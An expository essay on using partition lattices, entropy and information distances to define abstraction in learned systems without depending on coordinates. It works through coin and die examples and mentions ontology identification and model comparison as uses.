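# Partition lattices as a coordinate-free definition of abstraction in learned systems

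## What a coordinate-free definition of abstraction has to do

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping groups that together cover it. For example, we can partition vertebrates into fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, or into those that fly and those that do not. Each partition treats some different things as the same, which is roughly what people mean by an abstraction. All the partitions of a set, ordered from coarse to fine, form its partition lattice. Several information theorists and AI researchers have proposed using this lattice to define abstraction mathematically. Part of the appeal is that a partition does not depend on the names, numbers or units attached to its groups.

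That independence matters because a computer can store the same content in many forms. One program may store the temperature on a mild day as 20, in Celsius, and another as 68, in Fahrenheit. A neural network may instead represent temperature as a position along a line in a hundred-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of a hundred artificial neurons. If the line runs at an angle to the axes, every neuron's activity shifts a little as the weather warms, and no single neuron holds the reading. Rotating the line and adjusting the next layer to match changes all the stored numbers but leaves the network's output the same. A definition of "the concept temperature" should give the same answer in all these cases, and a definition that does is called coordinate-free.

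Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much a choice of coordinates can change an analysis. Suppose one layer produces a vector h and the next multiplies it by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because WD⁻¹Dh = Wh. Cain made this replacement in a small network trained to read handwritten digits, and the predictions stayed the same on every test image. But cosine similarity changed by 0.13 on average. Researchers often use this measure of the angle between two vectors to judge whether a model treats two inputs as alike. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average overlap of 0.72 (shared members divided by all members of either list). For two lists of ten, that overlap means only about 1.6 of the ten neighbours dropped out, though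 Cain interprets it as 28% of neighbours changing. An image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs showed a smaller change in cosine similarity, 0.05, and almost the same overlap.

Algebra alone shows that the predictions stay the same, and the size of the distortion depends on the choice of D. Still, a researcher cannot tell from a trained network's predictions which of the equivalent versions training produced.

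### Variables as partitions

An outcome set is a set of possibilities, such as states of the world or inputs to a model, with a probability for each. A variable assigns a value to every outcome. Someone who reads the value learns only that the actual outcome is one of those with that value. All the outcomes that share a given value form a block, and the blocks together form the variable's partition.

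Toss two fair coins. The outcome set has four members, each with probability 1/4.

| Variable | HH | HT | TH | TT | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coin, heads = 1, tails = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |
| First coin, heads = −3, tails = 17 | −3 | −3 | 17 | 17 | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |
| Second coin, heads = 1, tails = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | {HH, TH}, {HT, TT} |
| Number of heads | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | {HH}, {HT, TH}, {TT} |

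The top two rows have different numbers and different averages but the same partition. Li and Chong (2007), in *A Group Theoretic Model for Information*, state the general rule that two variables carry the same information, and so have the same partition, exactly when a one-to-one correspondence turns the values of one into the values of the other. This is true of Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is also true of Celsius and the whole vector of a hundred neurons, provided that the vector depends only on temperature and different temperatures give different vectors.

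The partition has to be defined on the whole activity vector. Suppose two neurons have activities x and y, where x is 1 if the first coin lands heads and y is 1 if the second does. Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives one of the neurons activity (x + y)/√2, which takes one value on TT, another on HT and TH, and a third on HH. That neuron used to encode one coin's result and now encodes the number of heads. The two neurons together still separate all four outcomes, so their joint partition is unchanged, but their individual partitions are different. Partitions don't depend on how a variable's values are labeled, but they still depend on which variables one starts with.

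One partition is finer than another if it makes every distinction the other makes, and finer partitions count as higher in the lattice. Often neither of two partitions is finer than the other. For two coin flips, the result of the first flip separates HT from TH but not HH from HT, and the number of heads does the reverse. Any two partitions still have a join (what one knows from observing both variables) and a meet (what one can compute from either alone).

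Real temperature varies continuously, so its partition has uncountably many blocks, each typically with probability zero. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) describes the standard solution of replacing partitions with σ-algebras. The σ-algebra for an observation contains every event for which the observation can determine whether it occurred. On a finite set of outcomes, partitions and σ-algebras correspond one to one.

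### Putting numbers on information

A partition fixes which distinctions a variable makes. Information theory adds a number for how much those distinctions tell an observer on average. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the block on which X takes the value x. It is the average surprise at learning the value, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The number of heads in two tosses has block probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives 1.5 bits.

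Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y = y).

Let X be the first coin and Y the number of heads. Two heads or none settle the first coin completely. Exactly one head, which happens half the time, leaves it as uncertain as before, so H(X|Y) is 0.5 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty that Y brings,

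I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

here 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. As Li and Chong note, H(X|Y) is zero exactly when X is a function of Y, that is, when the partition of Y is at least as fine as that of X.

These formulas use only the probabilities of blocks, so relabelling the values does not change their results. By contrast, the variance, another common measure of uncertainty, grows by a factor of 3.24 when someone converts a weather record from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

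But the amount of information a variable carries does not identify which information it carries. The first coin and the second coin each have an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing how one landed tells you nothing about the other.

### Shannon's second theory

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering. The resulting theory measures amounts of information. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* (2024), which includes a review of Shannon's later work, quotes his MIT colleague Robert Fano complaining about the name "information theory": "It's about the transmission of information, not the information."

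Shannon (1953) took up the other half of the problem in a three-page note, *The lattice theory of information*. He had practical applications in mind, including channels with feedback and networks in which many sources transmit at once. With several sources, it matters whether two of them send the same information or only the same amount of it. Yu and Varshney (2024), in *Semantic Compression with Information Lattice Learning*, reprint the central passage. One can translate English text into Morse code, or into any other code that a receiver can reverse, and for most communication purposes the versions are equally good. Shannon likens them to the components of one vector in different coordinate systems, and proposes that "the information itself may be regarded as the equivalence class of all translations".

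The note attracted little attention for decades. Li and Chong adapted its definition to single random variables and then identified each piece of information with a partition of the outcome set. This makes the idea concrete because one can write a partition down.

Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018), in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction*, went further and treated abstractions and partitions as the same thing, regardless of how likely the outcomes are. They argue from the difference between clustering and classification. A classifier that labels every man a woman and every woman a man has zero accuracy, but it still separates the two groups correctly. The abstraction consists of the groups and doesn't depend on their labels, just as a list of animal classes in French is the same classification as the list in English.

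This is a stipulation rather than a theorem, and it is a broad one. Yu and colleagues concede that not every partition is of interest, and they study only those that arise from symmetries. Shannon also warns in his abstract that no single concept of information is likely to serve every application.

### Two uses

Some AI safety researchers want a coordinate-free definition of abstraction to use in ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of a model's internal description correspond to the concepts people use. The LessWrong entry on *ontology identification* describes an AI tasked with making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Although this goal is precise, the AI's representation of a carbon atom may change as it learns more physics, and then a goal written in the old representation no longer refers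 to anything.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faces the same difficulty in trying to get an AI to report what it knows, because someone has to learn the mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The problem is pressing because of *latent* variables, which a given party cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that a capable AI may know much more than its questioners about variables that are latent for them, even when both see the same data, because it has learned a better model.

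In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make identical predictions about everything they both observe but use different internal variables. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the second agent's. In terms of partitions, this means that the second agent's partition is at least as fine as the first's, a condition that doesn't depend on how either agent labels its variable's values. Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to expect some agreement. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have done nearly all the work of picking out candidate meanings before they hear it. The evidence they cite for agreement between people and neural networks is looser. Today's networks seem to contain a good deal of structure that humans can interpret.

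The other use is comparing models. Neurons in separately trained networks will not match, so any comparison has to ignore some differences in coordinates. The standard methods vary in which differences they ignore. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), linear regression ignores every invertible linear change, while Procrustes analysis, which looks for the best rigid alignment, ignores only rotations and reflections. Even methods that ignore rotation can mislead, since *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows functionally equivalent representations whose tables of pairwise similarities look qualitatively different. Comparing partitions goes further than these methods by ignoring every one-to-one recoding, linear or not, and comparing only which inputs each model distinguishes.

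### Four tests

A definition should first be independent of encoding. At minimum, this requires re-encoding invariance, which means that a quantity stays the same when someone relabels the values of any single variable one to one. A variable's partition always meets this requirement, but it leaves out how the values are ordered. If someone shuffles a thermometer's scale so that 20 degrees reads 7 and 21 degrees reads 93, the partition doesn't change, although hardly anyone could use the thermometer. The partition doesn't record that 20 is closer to 21 than to 40. People who want "the concept temperature" may well want that ordering, and a later layer of a network that can only take weighted sums certainly needs it. The 45-degree rotation raises a separate concern, because a definition can be unaffected by relabeling and still depend on which neurons someone chooses.

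Second, a definition of abstraction has to reject most partitions. Yu and colleagues group bats with dogs as mammals, or bats with eagles as flying animals. These three animals have only five partitions, and with a little effort one can find a use for each. For example, grouping dogs with eagles separates them from bats, the only nocturnal animals of the three. But ten animals have 115,975 partitions and thirteen have more than 27 million, nearly all of them arbitrary. If every partition counts as an abstraction, we learn nothing about a partition by calling it one. The rule for rejecting partitions must also not depend on coordinates, as it would if it preferred groups whose members lie close together in a chosen space.

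The third requirement is tolerance of small noise, which partitions alone don't meet. Suppose a sensor reports a fair coin correctly except once in a thousand tosses. An outcome now consists of the coin's face and whether the sensor erred. The coin splits these four outcomes into two pairs, the sensor's report splits them into two different pairs, and neither partition is finer. The partitions of two independent coins are related in the same way. Only the probabilities distinguish the two cases. The sensor's report and the coin share about 0.99 bits of information, while two independent coins share none. A usable definition therefore needs a notion of "nearly the same partition". Wentworth and Lorell build one into their theorems by replacing "is a function of" with "has low entropy given", and they remark that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate.

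Finally, the definition has to be computable on a real network. The handwritten digits in Cain's first experiment are only eight pixels by eight, with 17 shades of grey, but that allows more than 10⁷⁸ possible inputs. Nobody can list that outcome set, let alone its partitions. Restricting the candidate partitions in advance helps. Yu and colleagues, for example, computed 31,232 symmetry-based partitions of a four-dimensional grid with 25 points to a side, but a trained network does not come with such a grid. In practice, a researcher has a sample of inputs and a vector of real numbers for each. Two inputs seldom produce exactly the same vector, so grouping inputs by identical vectors puts nearly every input in a block of its own.

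## Turning variables into partitions and combining them

The outcome set for a die roll is the die's six faces. Ann sees only a variable with the value 0 on faces 1 and 2, 1 on faces 3 and 4, and 2 on faces 5 and 6. Her partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, or 12|34|56 for short. Ben sees a different variable, with the partition 12|35|46. Only Ann can tell 3 from 5, and only Ben can tell 3 from 4, so neither partition is finer than the other.

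### Join and meet

To find the join, intersect each of Ann's blocks with each of Ben's and keep the intersections that are not empty.

| | Ben: 12 | Ben: 35 | Ben: 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 12 | 12 | – | – |
| Ann: 34 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Ann: 56 | – | 5 | 6 |

The join is 12|3|4|5|6. If Ann and Ben pool what they saw, they know the face unless it is 1 or 2.

The blocks of the meet are the connected groups formed by linking any two outcomes that share a block in either partition. Faces 3, 4, 5 and 6 form one group because Ann's partition links 3 to 4, and Ben's links 3 to 5 and 4 to 6. Faces 1 and 2 share a block in both partitions and have no link to the others, so the meet is 12|3456. In *The Logic of Partitions*, Ellerman compares the procedure to drops of liquid that merge when they touch.

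The meet doesn't separate 3 from 6, even though Ann and Ben can both tell them apart, because a chain of links through 4 connects them. The meet contains only what Ann and Ben could each compute alone. Any variable that Ann can compute has the same value on 3 and 4, and any variable that Ben can compute has the same value on 4 and 6, so a variable that both can compute has the same value on 3 and 6. Of the ten pairs of faces that both Ann and Ben can distinguish, the meet separates eight.

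Gottwald and Braun connect the meet with the economist Robert Aumann's notion of common knowledge. Suppose the die shows 3. Ann and Ben both know it isn't 6. But Ann can't rule out 4, and if the face were 4, Ben would know only that it was in the block 46. So Ann doesn't know that Ben knows it isn't 6. The most specific fact that is common knowledge (each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on) is that the face is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

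*An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* gives an algorithm for finding the meet from a table of joint probabilities. The algorithm draws a dot for each value of each variable, and a line between two dots if those values occur together with positive probability. The connected groups of dots are the blocks of the meet. Ann's three values and Ben's three have five lines between them and form two groups. The running time grows with the square of the total number of values, so a computer can easily handle two variables with a thousand values each, whose table has a million cells. The join is even easier to find, because its blocks are the cells with positive probability.

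### Lattices drawn upside down

In this terminology the single-block partition is at the bottom of the lattice, and the partition that separates every outcome is at the top. Many authors use the opposite order. Ellerman points out that older texts on the "lattice of partitions" often deal with equivalence relations instead. An equivalence relation consists of the pairs of outcomes that count as the same. A finer partition has fewer such pairs, so ordering the relations by inclusion puts the finest at the bottom and swaps join and meet. The *partition* page on nLab, a mathematics wiki, uses this convention. Under this convention, the "meet" of Ann's and Ben's partitions is 12|3|4|5|6.

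A reader can tell which convention a paper uses by whether it puts the one-block partition at the top or bottom of the lattice. Yu and colleagues also call the join the coarsest common refinement and the meet the finest common coarsening, names that mean the same thing under both conventions.

The lattice is older than information theory. Ellerman says that nineteenth-century mathematicians, including Richard Dedekind and Ernst Schröder, knew both operations. *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (2022) traces the lattice of equivalence relations to work by Ore in 1942, and says Shannon observed that his lattices of information fit inside it.

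### Information does not combine like area

Partitions do not obey the distributive laws that hold for numbers and for overlapping regions on a page. In arithmetic, 3 × (4 + 5) equals 3 × 4 + 3 × 5. Similarly, the part of region A that lies in B or C consists of the part in B together with the part in C. Venn diagrams rely on such laws.

Toss two fair coins. Let Y be the first coin, Z the second, and X = Y xor Z, which records whether they differ.

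| Variable | Partition |
|---|---|
| Y | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} |
| Z | {HH, TH}, {HT, TT} |
| X | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} |

Write ∨ for join and ∧ for meet. Y ∨ Z separates all four outcomes, and X is coarser than that, so

X ∧ (Y ∨ Z) = X.

Now take the meets first. X links HH to TT and HT to TH, and Y links HH to HT, so the links connect all four outcomes and X ∧ Y has one block. X ∧ Z also has one block, for the same reason. Joining two one-block partitions gives one block again, so

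(X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z) = {HH, HT, TH, TT}.

The first expression contains one bit of information, and the second contains none. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses this lattice as its example of non-distributivity. Vidmar (2019), in *Arithmetic of (independent) sigma-fields on probability spaces*, uses the same coins to show that the law also fails with join and meet exchanged, since X ∨ (Y ∧ Z) is X, while (X ∨ Y) ∧ (X ∨ Z) separates all four outcomes. Whether the two coins differ can't be determined from either coin alone. This kind of information is known as synergy, and attempts to measure it face the same difficulty.

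Other algebraic laws don't help. Li and Chong note that every finite lattice embeds in some finite partition lattice. A law that fails in even one finite lattice therefore also fails for some partitions.

Vidmar proves that distributivity holds in one useful case, when the pieces come from independent sources. Suppose someone rolls a red die and a blue die, and Ann and Ben each see one partition of the red faces and one of the blue. The information they share about the pair of dice is then the join of what they share about red and what they share about blue. The xor example falls outside this case because X depends on both coins.

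### "Everything except this concept"

Once we have a partition for one concept, we may want another for everything else. In a lattice, this second partition is called a complement of the first. It must supply all the information the first one lacks, so that their join separates every outcome, and share nothing with it, so that their meet has one block.

A complement always exists. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* constructs one by numbering the outcomes within each block and grouping outcomes with the same number. If we number each of Ann's blocks 12|34|56 in increasing order, the complement is 135|246, which separates odd faces from even ones. Other numberings also work. If 4 comes before 3 in the middle block, the complement is 145|236. Depending on the numbering, the construction can yield any of four complements for Ann's partition.

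The second coin is a complement of the first, and so is X, since anyone who knows the first coin and whether the coins differ can work out the second. "Everything except the first coin" could therefore mean either the second coin or X, even though these two are independent of each other.

Complements of the same partition can also differ in fineness. The partition {HH, HT}, {TH}, {TT} gives the first coin and, if that coin landed tails, the second coin as well. It meets both conditions for being a complement of the second coin, although it reveals the second coin half the time. The first coin alone is also a complement of the second, and it is strictly coarser.

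This last example also breaks the weaker modular law, which requires A ∨ (B ∧ C) to equal (A ∨ B) ∧ C whenever A is coarser than C. If A is the first coin, B the second and C the three-block partition, the left side is A and the right side is C.

Requiring a complement to be statistically independent of the original would exclude the three-block partition, but Vidmar shows that such a complement may not exist. Consider the partition that records whether at least one coin landed heads: {HH, HT, TH}, {TT}. Its second block has probability 1/4, so TT would have to make up a quarter of the probability of each block in an independent complement. Since TT is a single outcome and can lie in only one block, the complement could have only one block and would supply no information. Even when independent complements exist, they need not be unique. For example, the second coin and X are both independent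 complements of the first coin.

"Everything except this concept" has no single meaning in the partition lattice, because a partition can have more than one complement. Anyone who uses the phrase has to choose a complement using a criterion from outside the lattice.

### How many partitions there are

Two outcomes have 2 partitions, three have 5, four have 15 and five have 52. Ann's and Ben's partitions are two of the 203 partitions of six faces, and eight outcomes have 4,140. These are the Bell numbers, and each one follows from those before it. Pick one outcome from a set of n + 1 and suppose that k of the others lie outside its block. There are C(n, k) ways to choose those k outcomes and B(k) ways to partition them, so

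B(n + 1) = Σ C(n, k) B(k), with k running from 0 to n and B(0) = 1.

For four outcomes the sum is 1·1 + 3·1 + 3·2 + 1·5 = 15. The numbers grow faster than any exponential.

Considering only the partitions that can be built from a few variables of interest may not rule out any partitions. *On a Connection between Information and Group Lattices* (2011), a later review version of Li and Chong's work, starts with four partitions of four outcomes: 12|3|4, 14|2|3, 23|1|4 and 34|1|2. The meet of the first two is 124|3, the meet of the last two is 234|1, and the join of those results is 24|1|3, which was not among the original four. Taking further joins and meets eventually produces all 15 partitions of the four outcomes.

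### Partitions from symmetries

Yu and colleagues use symmetries to reduce the number of candidates. A symmetry here is a reversible rearrangement of the outcomes. A collection of rearrangements forms a group if it includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. Two outcomes lie in the same orbit if some member of the group takes one to the other. The orbits are the blocks of a partition.

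For example, exchanging the two coins leaves HH and TT alone and swaps HT with TH. The orbits are {HH}, {HT, TH} and {TT}, which form the partition for the number of heads. Ignoring the order of the coins gives this same partition. Allowing more rearrangements makes the partition coarser. In Yu and colleagues' example with polygons, shifts and rotations group all congruent polygons, and adding changes of size groups all similar ones.

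Li and Chong showed that combining groups mirrors combining partitions. With two coins, someone can turn over the first, the second, both or neither. These four moves form a group, which contains smaller groups called subgroups.

| Moves in the subgroup | Orbits | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | {HH}, {HT}, {TH}, {TT} | Both coins |
| Neither, second | {HH, HT}, {TH, TT} | Y |
| Neither, first | {HH, TH}, {HT, TT} | Z |
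| Neither, both | {HH, TT}, {HT, TH} | X |
| All four | {HH, HT, TH, TT} | None |

The join of two partitions corresponds to the moves that their subgroups share. The meet corresponds to all the moves produced by combining members of the two subgroups. The subgroups for Y and Z share only "neither", so Y ∨ Z separates every outcome. Together they produce all four moves, so Y ∧ Z has one block. Larger subgroups correspond to less information. Here, a subgroup with m moves gives a partition with an entropy of log₂(4/m) bits, which is 1 bit for each of X, Y and Z.

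The same link holds for any partition of a finite set if we choose the right group. *On a Connection between Information and Group Lattices* uses the group of all rearrangements that keep each outcome inside its own block. For Ann's partition, this group contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 720 rearrangements of the six faces. A smaller group can have the same orbits, but then the rule for joins may fail. For example, the cycle HH → HT → TT → TH → HH connects all four outcomes, and so do the four coin-turning moves. Both partitions therefore have one block, and so does their join. But the move that turns over both coins belongs to both groups, since it is two steps of the cycle, and it has two orbits. The rule for meets holds for any groups.

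Every partition comes from some group, so symmetry rules out partitions only when the allowed symmetries are restricted. Choosing which symmetries to allow can also bring back some of the geometry that partitions were supposed to avoid. Yu and colleagues don't use distance to decide which points belong together, but they acknowledge that defining some symmetries, such as rotations, requires a notion of distance.

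### Continuous variables

Suppose a spinner picks a number between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. The exact reading partitions the outcomes into blocks that each have probability zero, as with temperature, so the usual formula for the probability of an event given a reading divides zero by zero.

Probability theorists avoid this by working with σ-algebras, the collections of events introduced earlier. A σ-algebra contains the whole outcome set and is closed under complements, so if it contains an event, it also contains the event's opposite. It is also closed under countable unions, so if it contains events that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, it also contains the event that at least one of them occurs.

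The obvious way to turn a partition into a σ-algebra, starting with the blocks and adding only the events that these rules require, fails in a known example that Gottwald and Braun repeat. In the example, one partition comes from the exact reading and the other from a crude reading that shows only whether the number is below 1/2. The exact partition is finer, so its σ-algebra should contain every event in the crude partition's σ-algebra.

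For the crude reading, the procedure gives four events: "below 1/2", "at least 1/2", the event that always happens and the event that never happens. For the exact reading, the blocks are single points and only countable unions are allowed, so the σ-algebra consists of the countable sets and their complements. It doesn't include the event "below 1/2", which contains uncountably many points and leaves out uncountably many. Every event in this σ-algebra has probability 0 or 1, so judged by these events, reading the number exactly gives no more information than not reading it.

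The failure matters to economists who describe information with σ-algebras. Dubra and Echenique (2001), in *Measurability Is Not About Information*, showed that a more informative signal need not generate a finer σ-algebra. Blackwell's theorem, which relates how informative a signal is to how useful it is for decisions, therefore fails when σ-algebras generated this way represent the information.

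The repair is to include every union of blocks, however many, that has a well-defined probability. Gottwald and Braun also require that some countable list of yes-or-no questions, each answerable from the partition, be enough to tell any two blocks apart. For the exact reading, the questions can be whether the number lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and likewise for every other pair of fractions. A finer partition then corresponds to a larger σ-algebra. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2013), in *Information and σ-algebras*, reach a similar result starting from σ-algebras. They show that a larger σ-algebra means more information if a countable list of events generates it, and otherwise after one removes a negligible set of states.

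Infinite sequences of partitions still need care, as an example in Vidmar's paper shows. Someone tosses infinitely many fair coins, numbered from 0. Ann sees every coin except coin 0. Ben learns, for every k from n onward, whether the number of tails among coins 0 to k is odd or even. Together they can work out coin 0, however large n is. As n grows, Ben's partition becomes coarser, and the meet of the sequence contains only events of probability 0 or 1. Joining that meet with Ann's partition gives no information about coin 0, although joining any single partition in the sequence with Ann's would determine it. Vidmar quotes the probabilist David Williams's warning that this phenomenon "tripped up even Kolmogorov and Wiener".

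The correspondence between partitions and σ-algebras also requires us to ignore events of probability zero. For example, a gauge might show the spinner's exact number except at 0.5, where it shows 0.2. Its partition is coarser than that of an exact gauge, because it merges 0.2 and 0.5. But the spinner has probability zero of stopping at exactly 0.5, so the two partitions count as equal. Vidmar adds all events of probability 0 or 1 to every σ-algebra from the start, and remarks that practically none of the results would hold otherwise.

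This affects the meet even when the outcome set is finite. Suppose the sensor that reports a coin toss never makes a mistake. If the outcome set still includes the impossible mistakes, they link heads to tails, and the meet of the report and the coin has one block. If they are removed, the meet is the coin's own partition. The lattice therefore depends on the probabilities, but only on which events have probability zero. Even if the sensor makes a mistake only once in a billion tosses, the meet has one block.

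## Measuring partitions and the distance between them

The lattice ranks two partitions only if one is finer than the other, so it can't rank Ann's and Ben's. It also doesn't measure how much finer one partition is than another. Entropy gives every partition a size. It also gives a distance between any two partitions, which is one way to define "nearly the same partition".

### Entropy on the lattice

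Suppose someone merges two blocks with probabilities p and q. The entropy falls by

p log₂(1/p) + q log₂(1/q) − (p + q) log₂(1/(p + q)).

Merging two blocks with probabilities p and q lowers the entropy by (p + q) times the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p/(p + q). This amount is never negative, and it is zero only when one of the blocks has probability zero. A series of such mergers leads from any partition to any coarser one, so entropy never falls as partitions get finer.

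For any two partitions A and B, entropy also satisfies

H(A ∨ B) + H(A ∧ B) ≤ H(A) + H(B).

To prove this, let M be the meet. M is a function of B, so H(B) = H(M) + H(B|M). M is also a function of A, so knowing A leaves on average no more uncertainty about B than knowing only M does, and H(B|M) ≥ H(B|A). Since H(B|A) = H(A ∨ B) − H(A), substituting gives H(B) ≥ H(M) + H(A ∨ B) − H(A), which is the same inequality rearranged.

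The entropy of the meet is the common information of A and B, also called Gács–Körner common information after Péter Gács and János Körner, who studied it in the 1970s. Since mutual information equals H(A) + H(B) − H(A ∨ B), the inequality means that common information never exceeds mutual information. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* shows that the two are equal exactly when A and B are independent given the meet.

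Ann's and Ben's partitions, 12|34|56 and 12|35|46, are such a case. If the die is fair, each has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Their join, 12|3|4|5|6, has 2.252 bits, and their meet, 12|3456, has 0.918 bits. The mutual information is 2 × 1.585 − 2.252 = 0.918 bits, the same as the entropy of the meet. Once both know that the face is 3, 4, 5 or 6, their observations are like two independent coin tosses, so they share no further information.

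Common information is usually smaller than mutual information. For two fair coin flips, the result of the first flip and the total number of heads have 0.5 bits of mutual information, but their meet has one block, so their common information is zero. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, call a coarser piece of information an "abstraction" of a finer one and point out that mutual information does not correspond to any element of the lattice. In the coin example, no half-bit variable can be computed both from the first flip alone and from the number of heads alone.

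### A distance between partitions

Shannon's 1953 note proposes measuring the distance between A and B by what each leaves unknown about the other:

D(A, B) = H(A|B) + H(B|A).

If the die shows 1 or 2, Ann has nothing to learn from Ben. Otherwise she has narrowed the roll to two faces and could learn which one it is from Ben's observation, so H(Ben|Ann) is 2/3 of a bit. H(Ann|Ben) is also 2/3 of a bit, so their sum, D, is 1.333 bits.

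D is zero exactly when each partition determines the other, that is, when they are the same partition apart from events of probability zero. It is symmetric, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third partition is never shorter than the direct route. For any A, B and C,

H(A|C) ≤ H(A, B|C) = H(B|C) + H(A|B, C) ≤ H(B|C) + H(A|B).

The first step holds because a pair of variables is at least as uncertain as either one alone, and the last step holds because extra knowledge doesn't increase uncertainty on average. Swapping A and C gives H(C|A) ≤ H(B|A) + H(C|B), and adding the two inequalities gives D(A, C) ≤ D(A, B) + D(B, C).

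Rajski's distance divides D by the joint entropy:

d(A, B) = D(A, B) / H(A, B).

It runs from 0 for identical partitions to 1 for independent ones, and it equals 0.592 for Ann and Ben. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* gives Horibe's proof that the triangle inequality survives the division. Let x = H(A|B) + H(B|C) and c = H(C). Both H(A, B) and H(B, C) are at most x + c, so

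H(A|B)/H(A, B) + H(B|C)/H(B, C) ≥ x/(x + c).

The fraction x/(x + c) grows with x, and x is at least H(A|C), so the right side is at least H(A|C)/H(A, C). Exchanging A and C and adding again completes the proof.

These distances separate two cases that look alike in the lattice. A fair bit and a copy that is wrong 1% of the time are 0.162 bits apart by Shannon's distance and 0.15 apart by Rajski's, whereas two independent fair coins are 2 bits apart by Shannon's and 1 apart by Rajski's. However, Rajski's distance behaves oddly near the bottom of the lattice. A partition that only separates off a one-in-a-million event has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, which is also its Shannon distance from the one-block partition, but its Rajski distance from that partition is 1, the maximum.

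### Recovering a variable from its parts

Suppose someone computes several variables X₁, …, Xₙ from X and then deletes X. One can recover X if the join of their partitions is the partition of X. *An Information Theoretic Condition for Perfect Reconstruction* proves that this requires

d(X, X₁) + … + d(X, Xₙ) ≤ n − 1,

so the parts can't all be too far from the whole. When Xᵢ is a function of X, d(X, Xᵢ) is simply 1 − H(Xᵢ)/H(X). The condition therefore amounts to the familiar requirement that the entropies of the parts add up to at least H(X), as the paper acknowledges. It presents the geometry as a starting point for a theory of reconstruction.

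Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee recovery. The face of a die has 2.585 bits, so Ann's and Ben's partitions each lie 0.387 from it. The sum is 0.774, which is below 1, but Ann and Ben together still can't tell 1 from 2. The paper gives a stronger example, where X is a whole number from 0 to 12m − 1, all equally likely, and the parts are the whole-number quotients of X divided by 2 and by 3. The distances add up to log 6 / log 12m, which approaches zero as m grows. But 0 and 1 always have the same two quotients, so no threshold on the sum can ensure recovery.

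If the parts are independent, the condition is also sufficient, and the sum is exactly n − 1 when it holds. For example, if a number is never zero and is as likely to be x as −x, its sign and absolute value are independent, and their distances from the number add up to 1. If the parts recover all but a fraction δ of the entropy of X, the upper limit rises to n − 1 + δ. The distances can rule out a reconstruction, but confirming one generally requires computing the join.

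### Why this distance and this entropy

Statisticians compare partitions too, usually to check how well a clustering algorithm has grouped a set of data points, and they call Shannon's distance the variation of information. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, gives five axioms that only this distance satisfies when every data point counts equally:

- The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.
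- The distances from A to the finest partition and to the one-block partition add up to the distance between those two.
- The distance from A to B equals the distance from A to their join plus the distance from B to their join.
- If B only splits blocks of A, the distance from A to B is the average of the distances created within the blocks, weighted by each block's share of the data.
- The one-block partition lies at distance log K from a partition into K equal blocks.

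These axioms are enough to compute the distance between Ann's and Ben's partitions. Going from Ann's partition to the join leaves block 12 whole and cuts blocks 34 and 56 in half. Halving a block creates a distance of log₂ 2 = 1 within it, which is weighted by the block's share of the outcomes. Each of the two halved blocks holds a third of the outcomes, so Ann's partition is 2/3 from the join. Ben's partition is also 2/3 from the join, so the total distance is 4/3. Uneven splits also require the second axiom.

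The logarithm follows mostly from the other four axioms. Meilă shows that if the last axiom requires only that the distance not decrease as K grows, the other four still imply that it is a constant times log K. So no distance with a single upper limit for data sets of all sizes can satisfy the first four axioms and this weaker fifth one. Rajski's distance, which never exceeds 1, breaks the second axiom. It places Ann's partition 1 away from the one-block partition and 0.387 from the finest, although the one-block and finest partitions are only 1 apart.

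Many popular indices of similarity violate the fourth axiom instead. Meilă mentions the adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance agreement. With that index, the effect of rearranging one cluster depends on how the rest of the data is grouped. The correction is useful because two unrelated clusterings of a small sample usually agree to some extent. Anyone comparing the partitions of two neural networks from a sample of inputs has to weigh this benefit against the dependence on the rest of the data.

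*A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) characterises entropy by the information lost in a step down the lattice. It shows that any rule assigning a non-negative loss to each way of merging the outcomes of a finite set must equal a constant times the drop in entropy if it meets three conditions. First, the loss over two successive mergers is the sum of their losses. Second, if a coin with probability λ of heads decides which of two mergers to carry out, the loss is λ times the first merger's loss plus (1 − λ) times the second's. Third, a small change in the probabilities changes the loss only slightly.

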